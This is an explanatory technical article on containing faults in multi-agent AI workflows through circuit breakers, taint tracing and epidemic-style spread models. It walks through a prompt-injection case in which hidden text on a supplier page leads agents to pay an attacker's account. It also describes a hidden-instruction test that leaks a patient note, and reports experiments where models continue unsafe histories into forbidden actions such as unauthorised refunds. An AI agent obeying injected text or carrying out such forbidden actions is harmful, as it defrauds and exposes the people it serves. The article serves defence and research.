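# Circuit breakers and taint tracing for containing failures in multi-agent workflows

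## What circuit breakers and taint tracing do in a multi-agent workflow

A multi-agent workflow is a set of AI agents joined by defined channels, so that one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input. An agent is a language model that takes steps towards a goal by calling tools (a web browser, a database, a payment system) and exchanging messages. Dividing a job among several agents lets each one specialise, but it also lets errors spread. A false statement given to one agent can lead a later agent to make a mistaken payment or delete a file. Engineers call the spread of one fault through later agents a cascade. OWASP (2025), a body that publishes guidance on software security, lists cascades eighth among the ten most critical risks for applications built on agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes a cascade as a single fault growing into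 "system-wide impact".

Circuit breakers and taint tracing, two techniques from older software engineering, can limit the damage from a fault in a multi-agent workflow. A circuit breaker is a rule outside the model that stops messages or actions when a monitored signal crosses a limit. Taint tracing labels data from untrusted sources and keeps the label attached as the data moves, so an operator can see what a bad input has reached. Together, they let the operator halt the part of the workflow that a fault has reached and leave the rest running.

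### A false claim on its way through five agents

Take a wholesaler that restocks its shops with five agents. The Researcher reads a supplier's web page and takes notes. The Analyst turns the notes into a short summary, and the Writer drafts a purchase order from the summary. The Executor is the only agent whose tools change anything outside the workflow: it sends the order and pays the deposit. A separate Data agent reads the wholesaler's own warehouse records and hands stock counts to the Executor, which posts them to the shops' ordering system. There are two paths:

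web page → Researcher → Analyst → Writer → Executor → payment

warehouse records → Data agent → Executor → stock update

*Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes workflows as graphs, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second may read what the first produced. "Downstream" means further along the arrows.

Now suppose an attacker hides text on the supplier's page that instructs any AI system reading it to report that the supplier has changed banks, and that gives a new account number. This is prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or message that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. The Researcher notes the new number, the Analyst keeps it when shortening the notes, the Writer copies it into the order, and the Executor sends the payment to the attacker's account.

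The same failure can happen without a thief. If the page is merely out of date and shows an account that the supplier closed last year, the number passes through the workflow in the same way and the deposit still goes to the wrong account. A human colleague might question a dubious figure, but according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a language-model agent typically accepts flawed input as a valid premise and builds on it.

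By the time the order reaches the Executor, it may not mention a change of bank. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases by counting an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim, or if its conclusion would not hold without the claim in its input. Searching later messages for the original words will therefore miss many cases. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case built on GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that browses the web and writes reports. A web page contained hidden instructions to include a confidential patient note in the final memo, reworded in an analyst's style. The memo gave the patient's diagnosis and treatment but contained no exact string from the hidden text.

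Ordinary permissions do not help much either, because each agent has done only what it is allowed to do. The Researcher may read web pages, the Writer may write orders, and the Executor may pay suppliers. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about multi-agent faults in general, and uses the term "blast radius" for the set of agents, data and actions a fault can reach. Here the blast radius includes the notes, the summary, the order and the payment, but not the stock counts.

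### The circuit breaker

Circuit breakers came to agents from web services, where they have a long record. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits the engineer Michael Nygard with popularising the pattern and describes it as a wrapper around a call to some remote service. The wrapper counts failures. Once the count reaches a limit the breaker trips, and from then on every call returns an error at once, without reaching the service. ("Circuit breakers" is also the name of an unrelated training method that interrupts harmful representations inside a model.)

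Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes the usual three states. In the closed state, the breaker lets calls through and counts recent failures, resetting the count periodically so that occasional errors don't trip it. If failures exceed a threshold within a time window, the breaker opens, blocks all calls and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a limited number of trial calls through. It closes after a set number of consecutive successes, but a single failure reopens it and restarts the timer. The half-open state protects a recovering service, which can fail again under a sudden flood of requests. Staff can also trip or reset the breaker manually.

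In agent workflows, each tool can have its own circuit breaker. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), a tool whose breaker is open gets an infinite weight in the routing graph, so the agent's next step avoids it. After one successful trial call, the tool gradually returns to use.

This works for tools that break, but less well for false statements, because they raise no error. A web server that has recovered will answer a trial call, but so will an Analyst whose memory still holds the thief's account number. To contain false statements, the breaker needs signals other than failed calls to trip it, and the half-open trial has to check the content of the answer.

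Error rate is still the simplest signal. By default, the breaker in one of Microsoft's software libraries opens for 5 seconds if 10% of calls fail within a 30-second window of at least 100 calls (Microsoft, 2025). Busy web services easily reach that minimum, but the wholesaler's five agents make only a few dozen calls in a whole run, so a breaker with these settings would never open.

Spending is another signal, and it is easy to measure. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for many agents running at once, limits the number of tokens each agent can use (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token). The scheduler warns the agent at 85% of the limit, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) adds an alarm for abnormal growth in the amount of text an agent re-reads each turn. It also caps repeated tool use,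 and its strictest setting allows three tool-using turns in a row and ten tool calls in total. Its cost breaker blocks calls only after one has crossed the spending limit, so the bill can exceed that limit by up to the price of one call.

Loops often show up as increased spending, but a breaker can also try to detect them directly. *AgentLoop* (2026) compares each plan of tool calls with the previous one. It groups the calls by tool, sorts their arguments, and scores how much of the wording the two plans share. A plan that barely changes from turn to turn suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop.

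Odd behaviour is harder to identify. *SentinelAgent* (2025) uses a language model to look for it in single agents, in links between two agents, and in whole paths. In the example, a Researcher that suddenly writes about bank details would be an anomaly in a single agent. A bank account that passes from a public web page to a payment would be an anomaly in the path, and only an observer of the whole path could detect it.

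Rule violations require the least judgement to identify. A rule might forbid payments to accounts missing from the wholesaler's vendor file, or limit an agent to the permissions passed down by the agent above it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which deals with agents that operate computer networks, adds that an agent should stop when evidence is missing, a check fails, or observations keep contradicting each other.

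Designers choose what a breaker stops separately from what it watches. The smallest unit in use is a single claim. Xie and colleagues split each message into individual statements and send the suspect ones back for revision. If a statement keeps failing, the breaker drops it and lets the rest of the message through. A statement that is still only doubtful goes through with a high-risk tag. Other breakers stop one tool, one agent's outgoing messages, or the entire run. Microsoft warns against putting a single breaker over parts that fail independently, such as separate sections of a database, because one bad section can then block access to healthy ones. Shutting down the whole Executor causes the same problem, because it stops the stock updates along with the thief's payment. To separate the two, the operator has to know where each piece of data came from.

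### Taint tracing

Taint tracing starts with a list of sources and a list of sinks. Cai and colleagues define a source as any tool whose results may contain content that an attacker controls, such as a web search or an inbox. A sink is any tool whose use may affect security, such as one that sends email, runs code or, in the wholesaler's case, makes payments. A taint is the label that data receives when it arrives from a source. In Cai and colleagues' system, the label records which event produced the data and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

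After that, one rule does most of the work: an output inherits the labels of its inputs. Write ℓ(x) for the label of x, and suppose that an agent produces y from the inputs x₁ to xₙ. Then

ℓ(y) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

where ⊔, the "join", combines labels into the most restrictive result. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, the join is untrusted as soon as any single input is. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the same operation for secrecy. There a label can be the set of people allowed to read a document, and the join is the intersection: a text made from two documents is open only to people who may read both.

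In the example, the web page is a source, so the Researcher's notes are tainted. The taint passes from the notes to the summary, then to the order and the payment request. A policy that bars tainted data from the payment tool then blocks the request, however much the wording has changed. Costa and colleagues describe the same effect for a malicious email in a user's inbox. Once the email is in the agent's context, the system blocks consequential actions such as sending mail to an outside address.

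The rule is deliberately crude because nobody can easily tell from outside which parts of its input a language model used, such as whether a summary of the page drew on its hidden text. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that mediates everything its agents send and receive, therefore never drops a label just because the model seems not to have used the data. The drawback is over-tainting, where so much data carries the label that legitimate work stops. For example, the Executor receives the tainted order from the Writer and the clean stock counts from the Data agent. If both sit in one conversation, everything the Executor does next inherits the taint, including stock updates. Zhan and colleagues reduce the problem by tracking each call of an agent separately instead of the agent as a whole. If the Executor handles the order and the stock counts in two calls with no shared memory, the stock update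 stays clean. Under their rule, a call also becomes tainted only if it read something after that thing became tainted, so stock counts posted before the Researcher opened the page stay clean.

Declassification removes the label once a check outside the model has cleared the data. (Specialists often reserve that word for secrecy labels and call the removal of an "untrusted" label endorsement, but here it covers both.) Costa and colleagues have a second model, with no tools, read the untrusted text and answer in a fixed format. A reply limited to "yes" or "no" cannot carry a hidden instruction, but it can still be false. Similarly, an account number with the right number of digits would pass a format check even if it were the thief's. The wholesaler could usefully check the number against the vendor file or have an employee call the supplier on a known telephone number.

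*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying et al., 2026) writes such conditions down as explicit release rules. The system holds back each irreversible action until it has examined the whole path that led to it, then releases the action only if the task requires it and its target is authorised. A model's explanation of why the action is safe can serve as evidence but cannot remove a taint. This restriction matters because the model has read the same poisoned text.

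An operator can trace the labels forwards from the web page to find everything it affected, or backwards from a suspicious payment through the order, the summary and the notes to the page. Operators will often need to trace backwards first, because faults tend to show late. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting anomalies in multi-agent systems, found that errors in early steps, such as misreading a clue, often surfaced only at the end of the workflow as a wrong update to the system's state.

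The trace has to follow whatever influenced an action, which may differ from the evidence for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, point out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. A list of the references that the Writer cited for its order would show its evidence but could omit the page that changed the account number.

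### Trip, freeze, trace, quarantine, repair, release

Circuit breakers and taint tracing do little unless they are used together. Without a trace, a breaker must stop too much or too little, and tracing alone records harm without stopping it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 recorded failures of multi-agent systems, using AI-assisted annotation, and found that some part of the system detected the fault in about a third of them. The detection never led to a response that removed the bad state.

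A combined procedure closes that gap, and the wholesaler example shows the order of its steps. Suppose the Analyst has passed on its summary and also saved the new account number in a file of supplier notes that next week's run will read.

1. Trip. The Executor requests a payment to an account that is not in the vendor file. The request breaks a rule, and the breaker opens.

2. Freeze. The system holds every outgoing action of the Executor, and new messages along the main path as well. The freeze is wide on purpose, since messages may be in transit and nobody yet knows how far the fault has gone. It also has to be quick. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, a command to the busiest of three sites could take 2.3 seconds to get its confirmation, long enough for an action to slip through.

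3. Trace. Following the labels backwards from the payment leads to the web page. Following them forwards from the page leads to the notes, the summary, the order, the payment request and the file of supplier notes, which nobody looking only at the payment would have thought to check.

4. Quarantine. Those five items stay on hold. The Data agent's stock counts carry no taint, so the Executor may post them, and the freeze has cost the shops a few seconds.

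5. Repair or roll back. The operator removes the false number from the file, corrects the notes, and runs the Analyst and the Writer again in fresh sessions.

6. Release. The new order passes the vendor check, the hold comes off, and the breaker goes through its half-open state before it closes.

Systems differ most in how they handle repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording the chain of descent before deleting anything, because a hasty clean-up destroys the evidence of how the fault spread. Rolling the whole workflow back to an earlier checkpoint repeats work, including actions that affect the outside world. When Zhan and colleagues did this with LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, the replay re-ran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions. For a wholesaler, that could mean paying another supplier twice. A rollback also doesn't recover money that has already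 left the account. *AIR* (2026), a system for handling incidents in agents, finishes by using the details of the incident to derive a new rule that checks later plans for the same kind of mistake.

Airlock, Zhan and colleagues' system, blocks harmful actions but does not remove corrupted information from agents' memory. In one of their tests, a home assistant had taken in a corrupted schedule before the alert came. No containment policy could then get it to answer correctly, although Airlock did stop it from switching the lamps.

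Airlock lifts its temporary holds only when every site has confirmed its own holds, the central record has caught up with what happened in the meantime, and the remaining blocks still separate all tainted work from every protected action. If any of these conditions is uncertain, the holds stay on.

Zhan and colleagues also measured the benefit of a narrow halt by running identical workflows with planted content faults under Airlock and under the built-in controls of A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. They counted a run as clean if no tainted action reached a protected target between the alert and the end of the run. They defined kept work as the share of healthy work at risk, weighted by computing effort, that finished without being redone.

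| Response to the alert | Clean runs (of 42) | Kept work (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only the faulty agent (A2A) | 12 | 94% |
| Cancel all agents (A2A) | 42 | 0% |
| Quarantine all tainted work (Airlock) | 42 | 83% |
| Cut only the tainted routes to protected actions (Airlock) | 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent fails because, as in the example, the Analyst has already read the Researcher's notes by the time anyone stops the Researcher. The medians exaggerate the difference between Airlock's two methods. Over matched runs, the narrower cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more work than full quarantine, a gap well within chance. When a fault spread densely, though, it kept 100% of work against 54%. The narrower cut also lets tainted agents keep communicating. In a separate test on a physical smart home with a corrupted calendar, the assistant could still answer five of six questions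 correctly under the narrower cut, while full quarantine silenced it. In the home-assistant test, where the bad schedule was already in memory, the narrower cut let through more than thirty tainted answers per run because the experimenters had not marked replies as something to protect.

All these comparisons make the systems look better than they would in a real deployment, because the experimenters supplied a correct alert at a fixed time. The figures therefore measure how well a system responds after it is alerted to a problem. The runs behind the table also used scripted workers instead of language models.

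### Missed faults and false trips

The alert can go wrong in two ways. A missed fault is one that causes no trip, or causes one only after the harm is done. A false trip is one that happens without a fault. For example, if the supplier really has changed banks and the vendor file is out of date, the rule that caught the thief will also stop a legitimate payment.

A circuit breaker can miss a fault because the fault looks normal, such as a plausible but wrong price, or because the breaker is in the wrong place. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, includes a test of CrewAI, an agent framework that limits the number of steps. The model kept producing malformed tool calls, and each one raised an error before the step counter advanced, so the limit never took effect and none of the ten runs finished. A counter that every request to the model had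 to pass through would have recorded each attempt.

Tracing can also miss tainted text if the label is lost when an agent rephrases it, or block work needlessly if it marks too much as tainted. The damage also depends on where the taint enters. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that one improper access early in a chain may taint every later result, in which case stopping only the tainted part means stopping almost everything.

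Suppose the wholesaler's workflow runs 1,000 times and encounters a bad page in 20 runs. The breaker trips in 18 of those 20, and also in 49 of the 980 harmless runs. The miss rate is 2 in 20, or 10%. Many papers instead report recall, the share of real faults caught, which is 90% here. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs that the system flags or blocks, is 49 in 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of trips with a real fault behind them, is 18 in 67, or about 27%. An operator told only that the breaker catches 90% of faults would not know that nearly three in four of its trips are false.

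Cai and colleagues count individual flows from a source to a sink, while Dai and colleagues count whole tasks, so their false-positive rates are not directly comparable.

Other measures describe how a run ends. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. A system that refuses every task does well on this measure because it produces nothing harmful, so Xie and colleagues also report safe completion, the share of tasks that end with a usable result free of the injected error. They tested AGrail, a guardrail that checks whole messages between agents, on the AutoGen framework against attacks disguised as compliance requirements. The injected error was absent at the end of 89.2% of runs, but no run ended with a usable result.

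Dai and colleagues guard against the same illusion by using matched pairs of tasks, one harmless and one harmful. A system passes a pair only if it completes the harmless task and blocks the harmful outcome in the other. In the wholesaler's case, the system would have to pay the supplier whose new account is real and refuse to pay the one whose web page a thief has edited.

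## Mathematical models of how errors spread and what a freeze can stop

How soon a freeze must happen and which agents it must cover depend on how fast an error passes between agents and which ones it can reach. Several research groups published mathematical models of this problem in 2026, most of them borrowed from the study of epidemics.

### A contagion model with two parameters

Xie and colleagues model how a single false claim spreads through a workflow with fixed channels. In each round, every agent reads messages from the agents upstream and writes its own. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The adjacency matrix A represents the channels, with aᵢⱼ = 1 if agent i reads what agent j writes and 0 otherwise.

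The transmission rate β is the probability that one agent holding the claim passes it to one reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a round, through self-correction, an outside check or forgetting.

The chance that agent j fails to pass the claim to agent i is 1 − βsⱼ. If the upstream agents act independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

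fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))

and the update rule is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) fᵢ(t)

The first term covers an agent that held the claim and kept it, and the second covers an agent that did not hold the claim but adopted it.

Early in a cascade every sᵢ is close to zero. Products of small numbers then hardly matter, and the rule reduces to

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged. Applied again and again, this multiplies the error by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. The error grows if that factor is above 1, which is the same as saying that βρ(A) > δ.

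The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. If every agent forwards everything it receives to all its readers, ρ(A) is the long-run factor by which the number of copies of a message is multiplied each round. Five agents that all read one another give ρ = 4, because each copy becomes four. In a star with one hub and four workers, the hub sends a message to all four workers and each sends it back, so the number of copies quadruples every two rounds and ρ = 2. In a one-way chain, ρ = 0 because the last agent has no readers and forwarding stops there.

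Epidemiologists have long used this condition. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives it as β/δ > 1/ρ(A) and credits it to Chakrabarti and colleagues. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also uses a spectral radius to separate errors that die out from errors that grow.

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, 20 times per layout. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected once its output contained the exact codeword.

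| Layout | β | δ | Agents infected at the end | ρ(A), from the layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, two-way | 0.67 | 0 | 100% | 2 |
| Chain, one-way | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 0 |
| Chain with some return channels | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% | 0 to 1.7, depending on which channels |
| Mesh (everyone reads everyone) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 |

### Filtering, cutting and waiting

For the mesh, with β = 0.37 and ρ(A) = 4, βρ(A) is 1.48, about 59 times the recovery rate δ of 0.025. Stopping the growth by filtering messages alone would require cutting β by about 98%, to 0.00625. A filter that caught nine in ten transmissions would still leave βρ(A) at 0.148, about six times the recovery rate. Better self-correction alone would not be enough either. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round (δ = 1), the error would grow by a factor of 1.48 per round, because the agents would keep passing it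 to one another.

Cutting channels changes A itself. Isolating one of the five agents lowers ρ from 4 to 3, and splitting the mesh into a pair and a trio lowers it to 2, which is still far above the condition's limit. When every entry of A is 0 or 1, ρ is either zero or at least one, so with these fitted values early growth stops only when no loop of channels remains. Cuts still limit how far an error spreads, because an error inside an isolated pair can infect at most two agents.

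The update rule also shows how much further an error spreads when the breaker trips late. Suppose one of the five agents starts with the false claim and the breaker later closes every channel at once. The table gives the expected number of agents that hold the claim when the channels close, at the fitted β and at half that value.

| Rounds before the freeze | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
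| β = 0.37 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| β = 0.185 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Freezing the workflow after one round saves half of it, but freezing after three rounds saves almost none. Halving transmission is far short of the 98% reduction needed to stop the error from growing, but it roughly doubles the time the breaker has to act. The error takes two rounds instead of one to reach 2.5 agents, and four instead of two to reach 3.9. A filter that misses some errors is therefore still worth having if a circuit breaker can then freeze the workflow.

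Some of Xie and colleagues' own fits show the same effect. With their defence on a mesh workflow in AutoGen, the fitted β fell from 0.26 to 0.05. The condition still predicted growth, but the share of infected agents at the end of the run fell from 76% to 17% or less, because the run ended before slow growth could add up.

### Where the threshold misleads

In a one-way chain, which Xie and colleagues' appendix defines as each agent passing messages only to the next, βρ(A) is zero, so the condition predicts that an error will fade. But in their runs the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The wholesaler's main path, from Researcher to Executor, is also a one-way chain. At β = 0.92, a false account number would get through all three handovers at the first attempt with probability 0.92³, or about 78%.

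The spectral radius ρ correctly describes how errors behave in the long run, but an error in a chain stops spreading once it reaches the last agent. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti, 2018) explains that in networks whose links mostly point one way, a disturbance can grow strongly before it dies out, even when the eigenvalues indicate stability. The effect is strongest in networks without loops. Small errors in the map of such a network can also change its eigenvalues sharply. For example, if the map of a five-agent chain omits a channel from the last agent back to the first, ρ calculated from the map is 0, while the true value is 1.

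For a workflow that runs once from start to finish, adding up the paths is more useful. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run each task twice, once as it is and once with a planted error, and have a language model score how much each agent's input and output changed. From these pairs they estimate how strongly a change in what an agent reads shows up in what it writes. If W holds these responses for every single channel, the total effect comes from the sum

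I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

where Wᵏ covers all paths of k steps and L is the length of the longest path. The sum ends by itself, so there is no threshold to cross. Feedback between agents enters as extra copies of the agents, one for each round.

On held-out tasks, the method ranked set-ups by how strongly they responded to errors, and its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking across three Qwen models. A regression directly from planted error to final output had a correlation of 0.47. The method predicts the ranking more reliably than the size of the effect. Across ten sets of questions, its average prediction error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49, on scores between 0 and 1. An operator could use the method to decide which handover most needs a breaker, but not to estimate the chance of a wrong payment.

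### How far to trust β and δ

Xie and colleagues' curves fit well, but they had little to fit. Each comparison uses four points of an average curve and adjusts two parameters to match them. The fitting also starts every agent at the same level of infection, so it tests the total and not the order in which agents catch the error. (The delay table above starts from one infected agent, which goes beyond what the fit checked.)

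A codeword is also easier to track than a plausible lie. When the same team fitted the model to logs of real attacks, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points of coverage, from about 4 in the mesh codeword test. The transmission rate β varied widely even between frameworks with the same layout, so a value from one system can't be assumed to hold for another. Among star layouts, β was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph. Among chains, it was 0.985 for LangChain and 0.593 for MetaGPT.

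The model also uses the same β and δ for every agent and every round. But a reviewer and a copywriter presumably differ in how readily they accept a claim, and Xie and colleagues report that corrections become harder as a run goes on. They call the threshold a "theoretical heuristic" and "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor", which seems right. The threshold gives reason to worry about dense two-way workflows, but it doesn't show that a one-way workflow is safe.

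The assumption of independent exposures is harder to fix. Under this assumption, with β = 0.37, an agent that receives the claim from four other agents adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. But if all four repeat the same sentence, the later repetitions may add little, and the true probability could be much closer to 37%.

Shared weaknesses can also make failures worse than the mathematical model predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. It also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. If several agents read the same bad page, they may all fail at once without exchanging any messages, so a breaker on the channels between them would have nothing to stop. Yu and colleagues found that an error in the input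 shared by all agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the same kind of error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4.

Whether more channels mean more spread depends on how transmission is modelled. Xie and colleagues give each channel its own chance of transmission, so an agent with ten readers passes an error to ten times as many agents, on average, as an agent with one. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, compare this with a fixed budget per sender, where each new reader reduces the attention the others get. Under a fixed budget, the threshold does not depend on the network's density. *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (2009) derived the same contrast for disease. A group chat, where one message reaches everybody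 at full strength, is closer to the per-channel model, while a supervisor that sends each message to one chosen worker is closer to the fixed budget.

Niu and colleagues tested the first case with six copies of the model grok-4.3, one of which held a false answer. With two, four and five neighbours, the faulty agent converted an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of them, a third each time. The experimenters had shown each agent how reliable every source was, and the agents followed those ratings in all 420 decisions. The result confirms that conversions rise in proportion to the number of agents exposed, but it provides little evidence about how gullible agents are when nobody rates their sources.

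The same paper also shows that sparse networks can lose accuracy. If each agent's own answer is right 65% of the time and agents settle questions by majority vote among independent answers, an agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. Permanently removing channels would sacrifice that accuracy, but a circuit breaker can leave them open in normal operation and close them only after it trips. The paper's simulations of 32 agents also suggest that the risk of an error spreading widely rises gradually around the threshold. An error still reached at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs at a growth factor of 0.64, which is below the threshold, and did so in only 19.6% of runs at 1.20, which is above it.

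### Blocking everything downstream

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) models a bank's agents as a directed graph with no cycles and uses no probabilities. An agent that fails its behavioural test gets the status Failed. Any other agent becomes Blocked if at least one agent upstream of it, at any distance, is Failed or Blocked.

They then prove that the blocked agents are exactly the descendants of the failed one, meaning every agent that the arrows lead to from it. One direction is immediate, since each descendant has a failed agent upstream. For the other, each blocked agent has an upstream agent that caused the block, and if that agent is itself only Blocked, it has a cause further upstream too. The graph is finite and has no loops, so this chain of causes must end, and it can only end at a Failed agent.

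The breaker has four states, which differ from the closed, open and half-open states of web-service breakers. The failed agent is Active. Blocked agents that read from it directly are Triggered, those further downstream are Quarantined, and the rest are on Standby. Staff can use the labels to see how many steps lie between an agent and the failure and decide what order to investigate in.

In a simulation with 17 agents and 15 channels, the agent that directs trade execution was forced to fail. The rule blocked six agents and left ten running. The number blocked depends on the graph and on which agent fails. By the same channel list, a failure of the credit agent would block four, and a failure of the agent that reports on capital would block three. The count also doesn't measure what the bank loses. Two of the six blocked agents monitor position limits and raise an alert when a limit is breached,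 and a bank might want those two running during an incident.

The theorem holds by construction because the rule blocks everything downstream, so the blocked set equals the downstream set for any graph and any fault. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the rule corresponds to the worst case, where every channel always transmits (β = 1) and no agent ever recovers (δ = 0), so it needs no estimate of either parameter. For the same reason, it stops many agents the error never reached. At β = 0.37, an agent three steps down a chain would have had only a 5% chance of picking up the claim on the first pass.

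In a mesh, every agent is downstream of every other, so the rule blocks all five agents at once, even though only about half of them hold the claim after one round. Halting fewer agents requires a record of which messages carried the error, such as the one produced by Zhan and colleagues' call-by-call tracing.

The proof also doesn't establish whether a test will detect the failure or whether the block will take effect before the harm occurs. The simulation could not check either, since it used synthetic data, no language models and a deliberately imposed failure. The theorem's guarantee depends on a complete list of channels, and Narayanan and Nagaraj take theirs from the dependencies declared in each agent's configuration file.

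A shared file or memory that nobody declared can carry an error past the block. In the paper's example, one of the 17 agents indexes the company's logs and documents, but the graph shows it with no connections. If it indexes what the failed trading agent wrote and a reporting agent then looks something up in the index, the indexing and reporting agents would both belong to the true blast radius, but the rule would leave them running.

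The proof does not hold for workflows with feedback loops. If a Writer and a Reviewer read each other's work, the walk upstream can circle between them forever without reaching a failed agent. The rule could then keep each agent blocked because the other is blocked, even after staff had repaired the original fault.

Narayanan and Nagaraj fix this by unrolling the loop. They treat the Writer in round 1 and the Writer in round 2 as separate agents, with an arrow from the earlier to the later, and the system enforces a maximum number of rounds. This restores the theorem, and a failure in round 3 no longer invalidates the work of rounds 1 and 2. However, the system must record which round each message belongs to.

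### Quarantine as a term in the epidemic

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adds the speed of the response as a separate quantity, which neither approach so far includes. It models each agent session as susceptible, exposed to unsafe material, infected (acting on the material and passing it on) or recovered. Quarantined sessions count as recovered because quarantine also ends the spread.

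Infected sessions hand material to others at a rate λ and leave the infected state at a rate γ, so each makes d = λ/γ handoffs on average before it stops. If a recipient adopts the unsafe course with probability q, one infected session produces

R₀ = dq

new ones. With several kinds of model, R₀ becomes the spectral radius of a matrix that holds this product for each pair. Below R₀ = 1 a cascade stays finite, with an expected size of 1/(1 − R₀) sessions when all are alike.

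Closing channels lowers λ, filtering or better training lowers q, and faster quarantine raises γ, so each of these defences reduces R₀. For example, if q = 0.4 and there are two handoffs before quarantine, R₀ is 0.8 and the expected cascade is five sessions. Quarantining twice as fast leaves one handoff, which reduces R₀ to 0.4 and the expected cascade to fewer than two sessions.

Wu and colleagues measured adoption by giving agents the history of an earlier session that was heading towards a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised refund. The history ended with the harmful tool call written but not yet executed, and the only new instruction was "Continue". For comparison, the same agents received an ordinary task and a direct request for the same harmful action. A protected log recorded what the agents did in 20 scenarios.

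| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm on direct request | Harm after the unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

The Qwen row overstates the danger because that model, which also wrote the histories, was deliberately chosen as a version with weakened refusals. The other three models still went along with an inherited plan far more often than with an open request. If q were between 0.40 and 0.85, infected sessions would have to be quarantined before they had made, on average, 2.5 handoffs at q = 0.40 or 1.2 at q = 0.85.

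That last step is speculative because the experiment covered only one handoff and measured harm done by the recipient, not whether the recipient passed the plan on. Wu and colleagues warn against using it to estimate R₀. Each scenario also ran only once per condition, so a true rate of up to about 14% could still produce a result of zero in 20.

In a follow-up test, GLM-5.3-flash received the unsafe histories cut short at various points. All six harmful outcomes came from the 22 histories that happened to end with a complete tool call; the other 38 broke off in the middle of text. DeepSeek-v4-flash caused no harm with any of the shortened histories, but it stalled or left the task unfinished every time. A breaker that strips unexecuted tool calls from what one agent passes to the next might therefore lower q considerably while removing little other information.

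## Label tracing with proved guarantees, and what it costs in completed tasks

Ordinary software can keep a precise record of where data went. When a program multiplies a price by a quantity, a tracker can leave the customer's address label off the result because the address wasn't used in the calculation. Language models don't allow such precise tracking. *AgentSecBench* (2026) attributes this to the model receiving trusted instructions and untrusted documents as one sequence and calculating each next word from both. The only label certain to cover every influence is the join of the labels on everything in the context.

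A conversation's label can therefore only become more restrictive as the conversation grows. Once the Writer's tainted order has entered the Executor's conversation, a policy that bars tainted actions also blocks a later payment to a different supplier, even if the web page was harmless. This happens even though that supplier's account number has been in the vendor file for years.

Costa and colleagues measured this loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in four simulated environments (office work, travel, banking and Slack). With no attack, a plain GPT-4o agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the environments. With labels and policy checks turned on, it completed 42%. The designs below are meant to recover those tasks while still relying on fixed rules.

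### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Two designs, FIDES and CaMeL, build on the "dual LLM pattern", which the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans and calls tools but does not read untrusted text. A second, isolated model reads that text but has no tools with which to carry out instructions hidden in it.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, labels each piece of data with its integrity (trusted or untrusted) and its confidentiality (who may read it). When data is combined, FIDES combines each kind of label separately. A summary of the supplier's public web page and confidential contract is therefore untrusted, like the page, and only the contract's readers may see it.

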